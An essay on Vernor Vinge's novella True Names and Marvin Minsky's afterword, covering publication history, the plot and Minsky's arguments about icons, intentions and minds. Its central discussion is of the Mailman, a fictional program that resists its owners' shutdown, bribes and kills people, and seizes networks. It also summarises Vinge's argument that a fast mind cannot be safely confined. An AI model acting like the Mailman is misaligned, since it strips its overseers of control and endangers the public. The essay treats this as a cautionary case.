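# Vernor Vinge's True Names and Marvin Minsky's Afterword

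## The novella, its author and its world

*True Names* (1981), by Vernor Vinge, is a science-fiction novella about hackers who meet under false names in a shared virtual world, and what happens when the government learns one hacker's real name. The villain is a computer program that its makers abandoned. The novella is one of the earliest detailed pictures of cyberspace, published three years before William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made that word famous. A 1984 edition added an afterword by the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky, and a 2001 volume reprinted both texts among essays by computer scientists.

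### Vinge and the TALK conversation

Vinge (1944–2024) wrote fiction alongside an academic career. Born in Waukesha, Wisconsin, he studied at Michigan State and then earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge* (2008). San Diego State University lists him on its computer science faculty from 1972 to 2000, when he retired to write full time. A 2001 profile in The New York Times describes how his teaching moved from mathematics towards computer networks and operating systems, which he called "a constant source of story inspiration". This shows in the novella, where his hackers worry about where their processing is running, how many milliseconds a signal takes to reach a high satellite, and whether they have left a link open.

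Vinge had been publishing since 1965, when the British magazine *New Worlds* printed "Apartness". The SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* highlights another early story, "The Accomplice" (1967), in which someone steals time on a mainframe computer to generate an animated film of *The Lord of the Rings*. In *True Risks?*, the historian of computing Janet Abbate traces his lifelong theme of using computers to augment human intelligence back to his 1966 fiction. Two novels followed, but *True Names* made his reputation. He later won Hugo Awards for several novels and wrote a 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", his name for the point at which machines smarter than people end the human era.

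The idea for *True Names* came from a chance online conversation. Vinge told Kevin Kelly in *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired* magazine, that his university acquired a small PDP-11/44 computer with a few dial-in telephone lines in 1978 or 1979. To work from home, he bought a very expensive display and a 300-baud modem, which carried about thirty characters a second. One day another user accosted him through TALK, a program that let two people on the same machine type messages to each other. Both had logged in anonymously, and after exchanging implausible names, each tried to work out who the other was. Vinge gave up first, saying that he had to go because he was really a personality simulator, a program that imitates a person in conversation, and that his artificial nature would become obvious if he kept talking. Afterwards he realized that he "had just lived a science-fiction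 story", as he wrote in his introduction to the 2001 volume, which Abbate quotes.

Most of the premise is already there: two strangers hide behind invented names, each tries to find the other's real name, and neither can be sure the other is human. The joke also survives as a rule of the fictional world. Simulators in *True Names* can keep up a conversation for a while, but eventually they repeat themselves or fail to cope with an odd remark. The plot depends on the characters' doubt that anyone will ever write a program that passes the Turing test by fooling a person for any length of time.

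### Publication and awards

Vinge dated the end of the manuscript "June 1979 to January 1980." Dell published it in February 1981 in Binary Star No. 5, part of a series of paperbacks that each contained two novellas. The other novella was *Nightflyers* by George R. R. Martin, as the *DELL "Binary Stars" Image Library* records. As was customary in the series, each author wrote an afterword to the other's story. Martin was therefore the first writer to add a commentary to *True Names*, three years before Minsky. James R. Frenkel, who edited the series, later edited the 2001 volume.

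Few of its first readers can have used a network. Krešo Josić points out in *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future* (2024), a University of Houston radio essay, that in 1981 home computers were still a novelty and the internet had a couple of hundred host machines. Abbate knows of only one comparable earlier work of fiction, John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975). Brunner also set a hacker against federal agents, but his hacker uses the network to alter records and so change events elsewhere. Nobody in Brunner's book meets anyone on the network, whereas Vinge's hackers spend as much time chatting as breaking into things.

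The novella was a finalist for both of the field's main prizes, the Hugo (Hugo Awards, *1982 Hugo Awards*) and the Nebula (SFWA, *1981 Nebula Awards*), and lost both to Poul Anderson's "The Saturn Game". A quarter of a century later, the Libertarian Futurist Society (2007), which gives the Prometheus Awards for fiction about liberty and the abuse of power, put *True Names* in its Hall of Fame, in a tie with Sinclair Lewis's *It Can't Happen Here*, a 1930s novel about the rise of totalitarianism. The society credited Vinge with giving the public its first glimpse of cyberspace and with showing how a struggle for control might spread into it.

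### The Other Plane

Vinge never dates the story, but his characters think of the ARPA computer network, which began operating in 1969, as more than half a century old. That puts the story around 2020. Ninety-eight percent of jobs require a "data set", a networked terminal with a screen. The government licenses the use of data sets.

A minority of users have something better, a device called a Portal that they attach to their heads to enter the Other Plane, a shared world in which the data networks appear as a landscape of swamps, castles and monsters. The skilled ones call themselves warlocks, though the government calls them vandals. The most notorious group is the Coven, which specializes in elaborate pranks against banks, tax offices and organized crime. Abbate describes anyone with enough computing power to enter as an outlaw by definition, which is a little too strong. When the police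 find the hero's Portal, he insists that it is still legal, and amateurs crowd into the Other Plane as the price of the equipment falls. The police object to how people like him use it.

To enter, the user sticks five electrodes to his scalp and relaxes into something close to self-hypnosis. Some users take drugs to do this, while the hero looks at the trees outside his window. The electrodes deliver faint, ambiguous signals, and the user's mind turns them into a scene that displaces his surroundings, much as a daydream does. Vinge borrowed from electroencephalography (EEG), a real technique that records electrical activity in the brain, but he invented the use of the electrodes to send signals back.

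The link to the Other Plane carries little data. A typical Portal runs at about fifty thousand baud, some 170 times the speed of Vinge's own modem but, he notes, "far narrower than even a flat video channel". It transmits cues rather than a picture of the swamp, and the traveller imagines the rest, including the damp in his boots. Vinge compares this to reading, since even a poor writer with a willing reader can call up a whole scene in a few dozen words. Unlike a reader, though, the traveller has to interpret the cues as the people who built the place intended, or the system throws him back into the real world. Kentaro Fukuchi, who reviewed the 2001 edition for a Japanese computing magazine, singles out this sparing use of data as one of the story's cleverer devices. It also matters to the plot, because if warlocks needed enormous bandwidth, the government could find them by looking for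 heavy users.

The scenery represents real computer systems. The hero reaches the Coven along a row of stepping stones, each of which is a routine that passes him from one information network to the next. His subconscious handles the technical steps while his conscious mind chooses the path. A spider that drops in front of his face is a guard program's challenge, and to give the right response he must recognize its species from the marks on its belly and make the matching gesture. At the castle, a fire creature named Alan rises from a moat of lava and quizzes him about earlier visits. Alan is a personality simulator that checks identities, and he wears an asbestos T-shirt in honour of Alan Turing. The castle walls exist only as the logic of a program, but they stop an intruder because that logic governs where he can go. The largest government and corporate databases appear as light shining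 from pools of water. A satellite 120 milliseconds away appears as a ledge near the top of a mountain, and the long glide down from it represents the gradual transfer of a warlock's processing to machines nearer the ground.

Vinge's characters disagree about why the warlocks use the imagery of magic. Two members of the Coven argue that spells and castles are the natural tools, because the mind handles such global ideas more easily than "data structures, programs, files, and communications protocols". The hero grants that they have a point, and suspects that governments have fallen behind the warlocks because officials refuse to indulge in fantasy. But he thinks the real reason goes back to the first computer games: magic was "simply a hell of a lot of fun". A later scene supports his view. The military turns out to have built a system much like the warlocks' own, with the same close coupling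 of mind and machine, but with olive drab in place of magic. Its fighters lose to the warlocks because they lack skill and computing power, not because their imagery is different. People evidently need some imagery to work this way, but it need not be magical.

### True names and automated government

The title comes from an old belief, which Vinge sets out in his first paragraph, that an enemy who learned a sorcerer's true name could destroy or enslave him with ordinary spells. In the story, a person's true name is their legal identity, and the hero's includes his tax and social security number.

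A warlock's true name gives his enemies power because it lets them find the person behind the pseudonym. Without it, he is very hard to locate on the Other Plane. He rents processor time on satellites through dummy accounts, routes his connection through several carriers, and encrypts it with methods that leaked out of universities over the objections of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. Abbate links this last detail to a dispute of the time. In 1976 the US government adopted an encryption standard with a rather short key while restricting the export of anything stronger, and many computer scientists distrusted the standard. None of the warlock's precautions help once an enemy can connect the pseudonym to a person with a body, a house and a job. The police can jail him or revoke his licence, which would leave him more or less unemployable. They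 can also watch what he does through his home computer. When the hero asks an agent how she saw through his disguise, she tells him, "It's simple to monitor your home processor and follow your every move."

Warlocks exploit one another in the same way. They build large programs to search government personnel files for quirks they have noticed in their friends. One member of the Coven has discovered that another is a life-insurance salesman from Peoria, and she reads everything he sends. Members don't tell one another their names, so that anyone arrested can't identify the others.

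Secrecy is the warlocks' weak point. The government is vulnerable through the way it makes decisions, which for thirty years has relied on automated central planning. Officials once wrote down in legal language how to decide a question, but they have increasingly replaced those descriptions with programs that work directly on the databases to allocate resources, suggest legislation and outline military strategy. The agents who arrest the hero come from the Department of Welfare rather than the FBI, which suggests where power lies in such a state. Fraud against the government is routine, and a warlock who goes by Robin Hood cut federal tax revenue by three percent in a year.

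Changing the decision programs is different from stealing money. Under written law, someone who wants the state to act differently has to persuade or bribe people, and other people can read the statute and object. Where the program is the law, whoever edits it changes the law, and every office that relies on it will carry out the new version in good faith. The investigators in the story discover the tampering only by luck. A few departments in the Federal Screw Standards Commission still keep their main records on paper, and somebody notices that the decisions issued in the commission's name do not match those records. Further checks show that the decision programs also differ from the paper copies. Only the older departments have paper copies to compare against, and about thirty percent of their programs show tampering. Nobody knows how far it goes elsewhere or who benefits. Making just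 the known changes would take a large team of technicians and lawyers several months.

### The plot in outline

The hero is Roger Pollack, who lives in the woods of northern California and writes "participation novels", interactive stories that his readers play through. On the Other Plane he is Mr. Slippery, a member of the Coven. The government finds him by guessing that artists and novelists would be drawn to hacking and good at it, and then watching the best of them. Agents led by a woman named Virginia come to his house and tell him he will lose his freedom and his licence unless he goes back to the Coven as their informant. They want the Mailman, whom they blame for the altered programs. The Mailman never appears in person. He communicates through a teleprinter, an old-fashioned printing terminal in a corner of the Coven's hall, and anyone who types a question on it may wait an hour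 or a week for the answer. Two members have already joined him in the hope of real wealth and political power.

Erythrina, one of the strongest of the warlocks, has independently become frightened of the Mailman, and she and Mr. Slippery agree to hunt him together. When Virginia's superiors grant them access to federal systems, the two take far more than they were given. By the end of the fight that follows, they have beaten the Mailman's forces and control virtually all the connected computing power on Earth, and the world economy is in ruins. They could rule, but they conclude that they could do so only by becoming worse than the government they would replace, so they give up the power.

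Ten weeks later Pollack is repairing government databases under supervision, and Virginia has forbidden him to meet Erythrina on the Other Plane. An old friend from the Coven warns him that something like the Mailman is still active, and he begins to suspect Erythrina. He goes to her cheap apartment block in Providence, Rhode Island, with a pistol in his pocket. She turns out to be Debby Charteris, an old and frail woman who started out as a keypunch operator. She has worked out that the Mailman was a program left over from a government security project, which everyone had taken for a person, or at least for some living thing. She has adapted what remained of it to hold a copy of herself. The Mailman's deception reverses one of Vinge's own, when he pretended to a stranger that he was a program.

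## The Mailman, and the people who defeat it

The characters have good reasons to think the Mailman is alive. Whoever altered the government's decision programs did it so subtly that only luck exposed the changes. The Mailman also bargains, makes promises and wins recruits over the Coven's teleprinter, and no personality simulator seems capable of that.

The government connects the tampering with the Mailman because of a failed break-in at the NSA. Officials take some comfort from the failure, because the NSA and the military run separate systems and the agents who arrest Pollack believe nobody has got into those. Virginia later admits that the failed attempts may have been a red herring. When the warlocks search fifty years of military and diplomatic records, they find large parts subtly changed or missing.

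Erythrina knows, as the government does not, that the insurance salesman whose messages she reads is Wiley J. Bastard, one of the Mailman's recruits. The Mailman won Wiley over by pointing to a revolution in Venezuela as the first demonstration that whoever controls a country's information services can take permanent control of the country. Venezuela suited the purpose because it had bought a lot of computing equipment in its boom years, all of it now slightly obsolete. Another member of the Coven, DON.MAC, supposedly ran the country. Erythrina has searched the Venezuelan databases and doubts this, and she thinks it barely possible that the Mailman had a hand in the coup. Federal investigators then check, and Virginia reports that outsiders did steer the coup.

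### The hour's delay

The strangest clue is the Mailman's slowness. Mr. Slippery at first thinks it is a trick, because the Mailman clearly has servants that act at once. When its teleprinter arrived at the castle, it appeared as a removal van, with a driver and a loader who immediately answered all the gatekeeper's questions. Erythrina replies that those servants were programs. She says the living part of the Mailman never answers in less than an hour, and that nobody would accept such a handicap just to mislead people.

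Erythrina concludes that the Mailman is far away. If a message and its reply take an hour in total, he is half a light-hour from Earth, about 3.6 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That would put him in the asteroid belt, on the far side of the Sun. No human has gone that far, so she reasons that he must be an alien. She also suggests a motive. Interstellar war is ruinously expensive, but an empire could wait until a young civilization came to depend on computers and then send a single ship. A small crew would hide nearby, work its way into the data systems and pick off anyone clever enough to notice. The planet would be ready to be taken over in ten or twenty years.

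If Erythrina's theory were right, the Mailman's delay should rise and fall as the Earth and the asteroids orbit the Sun and the distance between them changes. It doesn't, so she supposes that he adds extra delay to hide the pattern. This assumption makes her theory harder to disprove, and it should have made her trust the theory less.

Erythrina proposes a test of her theory that aliens are behind the Mailman. At such a distance they would have to send a signal, and she expects to find it hidden in data from a NASA spacecraft. Mr. Slippery doesn't believe in the aliens but agrees to look. With federal passwords and hundreds of borrowed processors, they search five years of transmissions in three minutes. The archive at Harvard holds plenty of irregular sources, but none that fits an orbit, and the signals from the probes are all genuine. Later, they use military sensors to examine every piece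 of debris within a million kilometres of Earth and find nothing there either.

The search rules out a distant operator but doesn't explain the delay. Both warlocks had assumed that any mind able to hold a conversation must think about as fast as they do, so only distance could slow its replies. But a mind that thought very slowly would cause the same delay even if it were nearby.

### DON.MAC

They do find one enemy, DON.MAC, guarding an orbital laser aimed at Pollack's house. He was one of the "werebots", warlocks who posed as humans able to turn into machines, and he often left a personality simulator in his place. Erythrina has watched him for two thousand hours since the Venezuelan coup without detecting a person. She believes the Mailman learned his true name, killed him and kept the simulator running.

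When DON.MAC turns out to command enormous computing power, the warlocks briefly take him for the Mailman, disguised as his own first victim. But this opponent fights in fractions of a second, and Erythrina notices small inflexibilities and a lack of imagination, the usual signs of a simulator. She decides that DON.MAC is an automatic defence system which the Mailman built from the dead man's pattern. The Mailman thinks slowly and leaves the quick work to programs that can't think. This works well against a bureaucracy, but in a fight the Mailman's own judgement comes too slowly to help.

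The warlocks defeat DON.MAC by taking away the machines it could run on. Deleting it doesn't work, because each time they erase the running copy, a hidden one starts. They cut it off from the satellites and confine it to a single military network between Washington and Denver, until each new copy has barely the power of the simulator that used to stand in the Coven's hall. More copies probably remain, but they can do nothing without processors.

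While clearing up, the two come across hundreds of trillions of bytes of program code deep in the military network. The code is so badly organized that even they can't tell whether it does anything. They consider it for a few moments and then scramble it. According to Erythrina's later account, this was the Mailman, and they killed it without knowing what it was.

### An abandoned kernel

Ten weeks afterwards, Erythrina gives Pollack this account. About ten years earlier, an NSA team tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a kernel, a small starting program that was neither very effective nor very aware. It was meant to live inside large systems and gradually grow in power and awareness, regardless of its operators' policies or mistakes. The managers cancelled the project because it was expensive and ran slowly, and because they saw it as either a Frankenstein's monster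 or a threat to their own positions. Someone left a copy of the kernel behind, and it grew, partly by design and partly because the networks around it were growing.

She says that she studied what was left of the program and traced it back to the original project, but she calls the forgotten copy "my guess". She supports the guess by recalling that researchers are careless, and that her own team, working on the orbital lasers, lost thousands of megabytes "between the cracks" of its databases. Nobody in the story checks her account. She also has a stake in it, because she tells it while asking Pollack to accept her own use of the kernel, and a "poor little Mailman" that only followed its design makes a more reassuring home than a murderer would.

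Her figures do hang together. She says that the program needed hours of processing for seconds of self-awareness, and that by the time of its destruction it had been aware for only fifteen or twenty hours in all. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one second of awareness took one hour of computing:

| Total awareness | In seconds | Computing needed | Running without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
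| 15 hours | 54,000 | 54,000 hours | about 6.2 years |
| 20 hours | 72,000 | 72,000 hours | about 8.2 years |

At an hour per second, the program would have needed six to eight years, which fits one that someone abandoned about a decade ago. At two hours per second, it would have needed twelve to sixteen years, longer than it had existed. The rate presumably improved as the networks grew, so an hour per second can only be an average.

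At the same rate, a reply that took the Mailman an hour would contain one second of conscious thought, and one that took a week would contain less than three minutes. Some replies ran to several thousand words, so ordinary programs must have done most of the writing. At one point DON.MAC refers to the last thousand seconds of the battle, during which the Mailman would have been conscious for about a quarter of a second.

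The program's design makes it dangerous even if it means no harm. It is reasonable to want a security program that can withstand an operator who switches off a safeguard by mistake. But the designers asked for a program that would grow regardless of policies as well as mistakes, and an order to shut it down is a policy. Anyone who can give that order is therefore a threat to the system, and the owners are best able to give it. Erythrina says the Mailman was protecting the system from everyone, "even its owners", and suspects it would eventually have announced itself and used nuclear blackmail to bring the rest of the world into line.

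Some of the Mailman's actions don't fit this innocent picture. It bribes people, has probably murdered one, and leaves Mr. Slippery a death threat that ends with "SUCKER". It may have picked up that tone from the warlocks, though Vinge never settles this. The killing, at least, can be explained without malice, since the warlocks were the people most likely to notice what the program was doing.

### Brunner's worm and Ryan's P-1

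Two novels of the 1970s had already featured programs loose in a network. In one of them, Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider*, the hero releases a "tapeworm" that spreads from computer to computer. The essay *the conquering worm* quotes his boast that it breeds by itself, that he no longer knows exactly what is in it, and that it "can't be killed" while the network exists. Much of that would also describe the Mailman. Brunner's reader is glad that the government can't stop the worm, because its purpose is to publish the government's secrets. But if the hero had chosen a bad purpose, nobody could have corrected his mistake either.

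Real worms soon followed. Shoch and Hupp (1982), two researchers at Xerox, opened their paper on worms with a passage from Brunner. They had prepared an earlier version of the paper for a workshop in December 1980, two months before *True Names* came out. Their worms moved between machines to do useful work.

Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is a closer precedent for the Mailman than Brunner's novel, the only one Abbate counts as comparable. A student named Gregory Burgess writes a program that breaks into computers, learns from its failures and avoids detection. When it works too well, he sends a second program to kill it, hears nothing more and assumes it is gone. Three years later it contacts him, having taken over almost every computer in the United States and become conscious. It tells him that looking for resources and avoiding detection were similar enough to hunger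 and fear to start the process. It also kills an investigator to protect itself, by falsifying a flight controller's screen.

P-1, however, chats with its maker in fluent English, and *BYTE* magazine complained in 1981 that this was far too much to expect of 1970s IBM mainframes. The objection doesn't apply to the Mailman, because it is slow. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, cites the novella in a note as the example of a being "who was literally slow". By then Vinge thought the idea far-fetched. Getting the software right would probably take so many false starts that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

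The same paper argues that nobody can safely lock up a fast mind. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his masters has years of his own time to come up with helpful advice that incidentally sets him free. The Mailman, by contrast, thinks 3,600 times more slowly than the people who made it, taking an hour to do a second's thinking. It nearly wins anyway, because nobody knows it is there and its servants are quick.

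### Two people with the same power

Mr. Slippery and Erythrina defeat DON.MAC by growing as the Mailman did. They start with the government's permission and a single entrance to its systems. They borrow processors from a few hundred users, taking care not to disturb hospitals or air traffic control, then take spare capacity across North America, the computers of Europe and Asia, and finally the military's. Each step has a good reason, since the enemy might otherwise win. By the height of the battle, nearly a billion people are looking at blank screens, and thousands of aircraft are circling airports with limited fuel.

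As the two of them grow, the flood of data is painful until they learn to let the network's computers process it first, as parts of the brain process signals from the senses. After that their minds extend through the whole system, and Mr. Slippery notices every cheque anyone cashes. The officials in their bunker now fear the pair more than they feared the Mailman. They send helicopter gunships to kill Pollack at home, and he diverts the attack into the Pacific.

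During a pause in the fighting, DON.MAC offers to share power. It says the three of them could rule like gods as long as they don't fight one another, and it detonates three warheads in their silos in Utah to make its point. It tells Mr. Slippery that he has no way back, because the government knows his true name and how dangerous he is, and will kill him even if he destroys the Mailman and surrenders. Mr. Slippery finds this reasoning sound, and it would keep anyone who had seized power from ever giving it up.

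After she and Mr. Slippery defeat the Mailman, Erythrina herself raises the possibility of taking over the world. Her simulations show that they would have to destroy "four, maybe six, major cities" to subdue the military forces outside their control. Hidden command centres would raise that number, and they would also need a secret police. Their refusal does them credit, but it depends on how much harm a takeover would do. If they had controlled every weapon on Earth, they could have ruled with fewer deaths, and refusing would have been harder.

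Surrender is also dangerous. Mr. Slippery misdirects the approaching soldiers, starts negotiating for his safety, and then shuts down his new abilities one by one, which leaves him less and less able to change his mind. Partway through, he sees that Erythrina is lagging behind, and it occurs to him that one person could rule as easily as two. By then he is weaker than the government and can't stop her. She gives up her abilities too, but only her own character makes her do it.

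DON.MAC's prediction proves wrong. The government lets Pollack and Erythrina live because it still fears the Mailman and has no other experts, and Pollack doubts that such a paranoid organization would trust its own people with the training. It uses each of them as a check on the other. It bans them from meeting so that they can't conspire, and it allows only one on the Other Plane at a time so that the other stays in reserve as a weapon. Virginia tells Pollack that the government could hardly tolerate him if there weren't two of them.

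The check fails because the government can't see what Pollack and Erythrina do. When a friend names Erythrina as the new presence on the network, Pollack alters the recording so that Virginia hears "Robin Hood". When he visits Erythrina, she feeds the eavesdroppers an invented, tearful conversation. Pollack comes armed, ready to kill her if she has become a new Mailman, but he acts on his own judgement and hides his suspicion from the government.

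### Erythrina in the kernel

Erythrina used those extra minutes during the surrender to work out what the Mailman was and how to adapt its kernel to accept any personality. Since then she has transferred a little more of herself into the kernel on every visit. She has had one stroke and expects another. On the Other Plane she already depends on a program that keeps a thirty-second backup, reloads her short-term memory when her attention wanders and, in a bad lapse, fills in for her for several seconds. The copy in the kernel goes much further, and she expects to go on living in it when her body dies. It will be as slow as the Mailman until she designs faster processors.

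She tells Pollack that he could probably still stop her. He smiles and shakes his head. On his way to her door, he had reasoned that a new Mailman would have killed him already, so his survival would prove her innocent. That is weak evidence, since the Mailman recruited people before it disposed of them. Stronger evidence is that she briefly held all the power alone and gave it up, but even then she was keeping the secret of the kernel from him.

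Vinge's 1993 paper describes four routes to superhuman intelligence. The Mailman fits the machine routes, in which computers or whole networks become aware. The warlocks take another, in which people are linked so closely to computers that they count as superhuman. Vinge calls this intelligence amplification and thinks it is the easier route, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He had hoped to show that it was also safer, but admits that he couldn't. One of his reviewers warned that amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite". Humans were shaped by millions of years of deadly competition, and a creature built from scratch might be kinder than "one with a kernel based on fang and talon".

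In the novella, the machine threatens everyone and the amplified humans behave well, but their good behavior depends a lot on which humans they are. Wiley had already joined the Mailman to gain power. Erythrina passed over Robin Hood, perhaps the most capable member of the Coven, because she thought he was a narcissist. Her copy of herself then combines the two routes by putting a human personality into a kernel that its designers built to grow beyond its operators' control.

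It is also not clear that Pollack's trust in her can extend to what she becomes. In his interview with Kelly, Vinge compared a person's essence in a growing mind to a thimbleful of indigo dye. The dye colours the water in a bathtub and leaves some blue in a swimming pool, but eventually the mind is as large as the Atlantic. In the 1993 paper, he asks what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown so great could have with the soul it began as. Pollack knows her as an old woman who turned down power over the world, and he has to hope that the far larger mind she becomes will keep refusing it.

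So the ending leaves the problem unsolved and puts a trusted person in the Mailman's place. Erythrina all but admits this when she tells Pollack that in a way she is everything he feared. He consoles himself that the danger is temporary, because processors will improve until everyone can have what now takes a planet's resources. He expects the future to rest on "the goodwill of one or two persons" for only some years or decades. During that time, though, nobody could make Erythrina let the others catch up.

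## Minsky's afterword on wishes, programs and minds

Pollack has to trust Erythrina without understanding what she is turning into. In his afterword, Marvin Minsky wrote that the whole novella "is about how we cope with things we don't understand", and he thought people understood their own minds least of all.

### From a banquet speech to an afterword

Minsky (1927–2016) co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Many consider him the "father" of AI, according to Barnes & Noble's description of the 2001 volume, *True Names and the Opening of the Cyberspace Frontier*. He spoke at the science fiction writers' Nebula Awards banquet in New York in April 1971, according to Fancyclopedia's *Nebula Award Weekend*, and returned ten years later and talked about Vinge's novella.

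Frenkel, who edited the paperback in which the novella first appeared, recalls in *The Man Who Finally Won the Hugo*, a 1995 convention profile of Vinge, that Minsky spoke about it "at length" in 1981. According to SFWA's *1980 Nebula Awards*, the Nebula banquet took place at the Waldorf-Astoria on April 25 of that year, two months after the paperback came out. Abbate reports that the speech led to the invitation to write an afterword. She calls it the keynote, but SFWA names Barbara Marx Hubbard as the keynote speaker and lists Minsky among the other speakers.

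The afterword's date is less clear. Abbate and the blog post *StillTrueNames* give 1983. The copyright page of Vinge's Bluejay edition gives 1984 for the afterword and November 1984 for the first printing. The later year is more likely, because Minsky writes that icons entered the mainstream of computing with the Macintosh, which Apple put on sale in January 1984. He may have begun a draft in 1983, but he is very unlikely to have finished it that year.

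A second version of the afterword is online, titled *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984) and dated October 1, 1984. It looks like an unfinished revision, since two passages appear twice, once reworded and once almost exactly as printed in the book, and the text stops less than a third of the way through the printed argument. The title suggests that Minsky was adapting the piece for *The Society of Mind*, the book on his theory of the mind that he was then finishing.

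### Icons and intentions

Minsky starts by imagining an architect who invents a way of getting from one place to another that looks nothing like a door, so no visitor would guess what it was for. If the architect adds a knob at waist height or a sign reading "EXIT", everyone will know how to use it. The sign correctly indicates the invention's use but misrepresents its construction. Minsky thinks all symbols work like this, keeping the details that matter for some purpose and leaving out the rest.

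The castles and swamps of the Other Plane are symbols of this kind. Minsky says that an icon shows how someone can use a program and doesn't need to show how the program works. Since the use is an idea in the user's mind, the icon has to draw on symbols the user already has, which is why Roger's watcher looks to him like a frog. This partly settles the warlocks' argument about magic. Magical symbols suit people who grew up on fantasy games, but they needn't suit anyone else.

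Icons leave things out, and Minsky notes that this can cause problems. For example, nothing on the Other Plane normally shows where the computers are, so when the warlocks have to defend the machines they are running on, they fall back on military maps and geographic charts. Minsky also mentions attempts to design icons that show programmers how programs work. These had mostly failed, perhaps because they forced the designers too far into the details.

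Minsky then turns from icons to programming. In 1984 programmers had to spell out procedures, and he thought this would soon end. People would instead express what they wanted through words, gestures or examples, and "immense, intelligent, intention-understanding programs" would write the code. Those programs would contain what people had learned about low-level programming, so nobody else would need to know it. This would require good new ways of expressing intentions, because programming languages describe only processes. Minsky expected that to be harder than it sounds, and dangerous.

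### Three risks

One danger is self-deception. People often say that they know what they want but can't express it clearly. Minsky objects that this assumes a self at the heart of the mind with "pure and unmixed wishes, intentions, and goals", whose only difficulty is expressing them. He calls this picture pre-Freudian. For example, someone who asks for a schedule that will let them get more done may also want more rest, and may not have decided between the two. A program that understood the request perfectly would still have to make that choice.

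The next danger is letting a servant, human or programmed, choose how to reach a goal. The more methods the servant may use, the more can go wrong, and the master may find out too late that the servant has misread the goal, "perhaps even maliciously". Minsky's examples are Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs.

The last risk Minsky describes, which he calls the ultimate one, is that "greedy, lazy, master-minds" will build programs that pursue goals and make themselves more powerful by learning and modifying themselves. These people will want the power but not the work of deciding what to ask for. If a genie offered you three wishes, Minsky asks, wouldn't you first wish to be told what you want most? The slightest accident of careless design could lead such powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of ours.

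In the online version, Minsky reverses the first two dangers, putting the servant before self-deception. The printed order suits the book better because most of what follows there is about how little people know of their own minds, which is the reason for doubting that they have clear wishes. The online version lacks all of that material.

The warning about servants was at least twenty-four years old. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had used two of the same tales. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, retells the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. He also retells "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a talisman for £200, and a man from the factory arrives to say that the machinery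 has killed his son and the company is sending £200 in sympathy. Wiener returned to both tales in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he concluded that magic is literal-minded and that learning machines probably will be too. He wrote that a machine programmed to win a war game will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory includes survival.

Minsky doesn't mention Wiener, and the two men blame different things. Wiener blamed poor communication between the person and the machine, and also speed, since a fast machine may do its damage before anyone has enough information to step in. He advised being "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really desire. Minsky doubts that we always have such a purpose. If he is right, Wiener's advice is sound but sometimes impossible to follow, however carefully people write their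 instructions.

### What the Mailman wanted

Minsky illustrates the ultimate risk with four machines from fiction. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* protect people from themselves. The computer in D. F. Jones's *Colossus* protects them from an enemy they didn't suspect, and Arthur C. Clarke's HAL considers its crew inadequate to their mission. The last example is the Mailman, where "the new machine has motives of its very own". Minsky repeats the phrase in the online version, so the wording was deliberate.

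It doesn't fit the story, in which Erythrina tells Pollack that the Mailman "was only doing what he had been designed to do", which was to protect the system, if necessary from its owners. On her account, the Mailman belongs with the first two machines, which carry a protective purpose too far. Her account is partly guesswork, and Minsky could answer that the Mailman's bribery and death threats suggest ambitions of its own. But he doesn't make that argument, and Vinge doesn't explain in the novella where such ambitions would have come from.

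The difference affects how someone could prevent a Mailman. If a program acquired motives that nobody gave it, its designers could write a faultless specification and still lose control. They would have to watch the program as it grew for signs that it had departed from its purpose. The Mailman in Erythrina's account would pass that inspection because it never departs from its purpose. The fault was in its original design, which called for the program to grow regardless of its operators' policies. A careful reader could have caught this before anyone ran the code. Cancelling the project would also have been enough if nobody had left a copy behind.

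Minsky's general statement holds up better than his example. He wrote that an accident of careless design would be enough to make a machine put its goals ahead of ours, which fairly describes the Mailman as Erythrina explains it.

### How to turn a corner

The rest of the afterword is mainly about human minds. Minsky asks how a person who is walking changes direction. Walkers first lean towards the inside of the turn, so that they begin to fall that way, and then catch themselves on the next step, which leaves them moving in a new direction. If they only took a longer step on one side, as a rower pulls harder on one oar, they would topple towards the outside of the turn. The walker thinks only something like "Go that way!", but the manoeuvre uses hundreds of muscles, bones and joints, and the scientists who studied it still barely understood it at the time.

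Minsky argues that thinking works in the same way. People who have solved a hard problem can usually say only that the answer occurred to them. He infers that consciousness specializes in using the mind's other systems, with little knowledge of how they work. In his account, it is like a user at a terminal picking names from menus, much as the warlocks do, so he calls the novella "a realistic portrait of our own, real-life predicament". In an after-dinner speech to a computer industry forum in 1985, he described consciousness as a door "between two big rooms full of hardware that you don't understand at all", according to a passage the blogger ^z copied out in *MarvinMinskySpeaks*. The two rooms are the outside world and the machinery in the head.

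Minsky explains why consciousness can't look into the second room with his theory of the Society of Mind, which holds that a mind is a large collection of parts that do different jobs. He suspects that the brain contains perhaps a hundred kinds of computer, each with its own design and internal language. Translating between two human languages is hard because each word can mean so many things, while translating between two very small languages is hard because they have too few meanings. If one part only detects edges in an image and another only tightens a muscle, nothing in one part's language has a counterpart in the other's, so there is nothing to translate. One part can activate another with a signal, but it can't learn what the other is doing.

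Better instruments wouldn't help much. Biofeedback devices let patients see or hear the signals in their own nerves, which can help them learn to use an injured limb faster, but they still can't say how the circuits work. Minsky points out that scientists owe what they know about walking to three centuries of mechanics and a century of control engineering, not to meditation.

This supports his warning about self-deception. When someone states a wish, one part of the mind describes, in simplified terms, other parts that it has no direct access to. If a program tries to work out what the person intends, there may be no single wish behind the statement for it to find.

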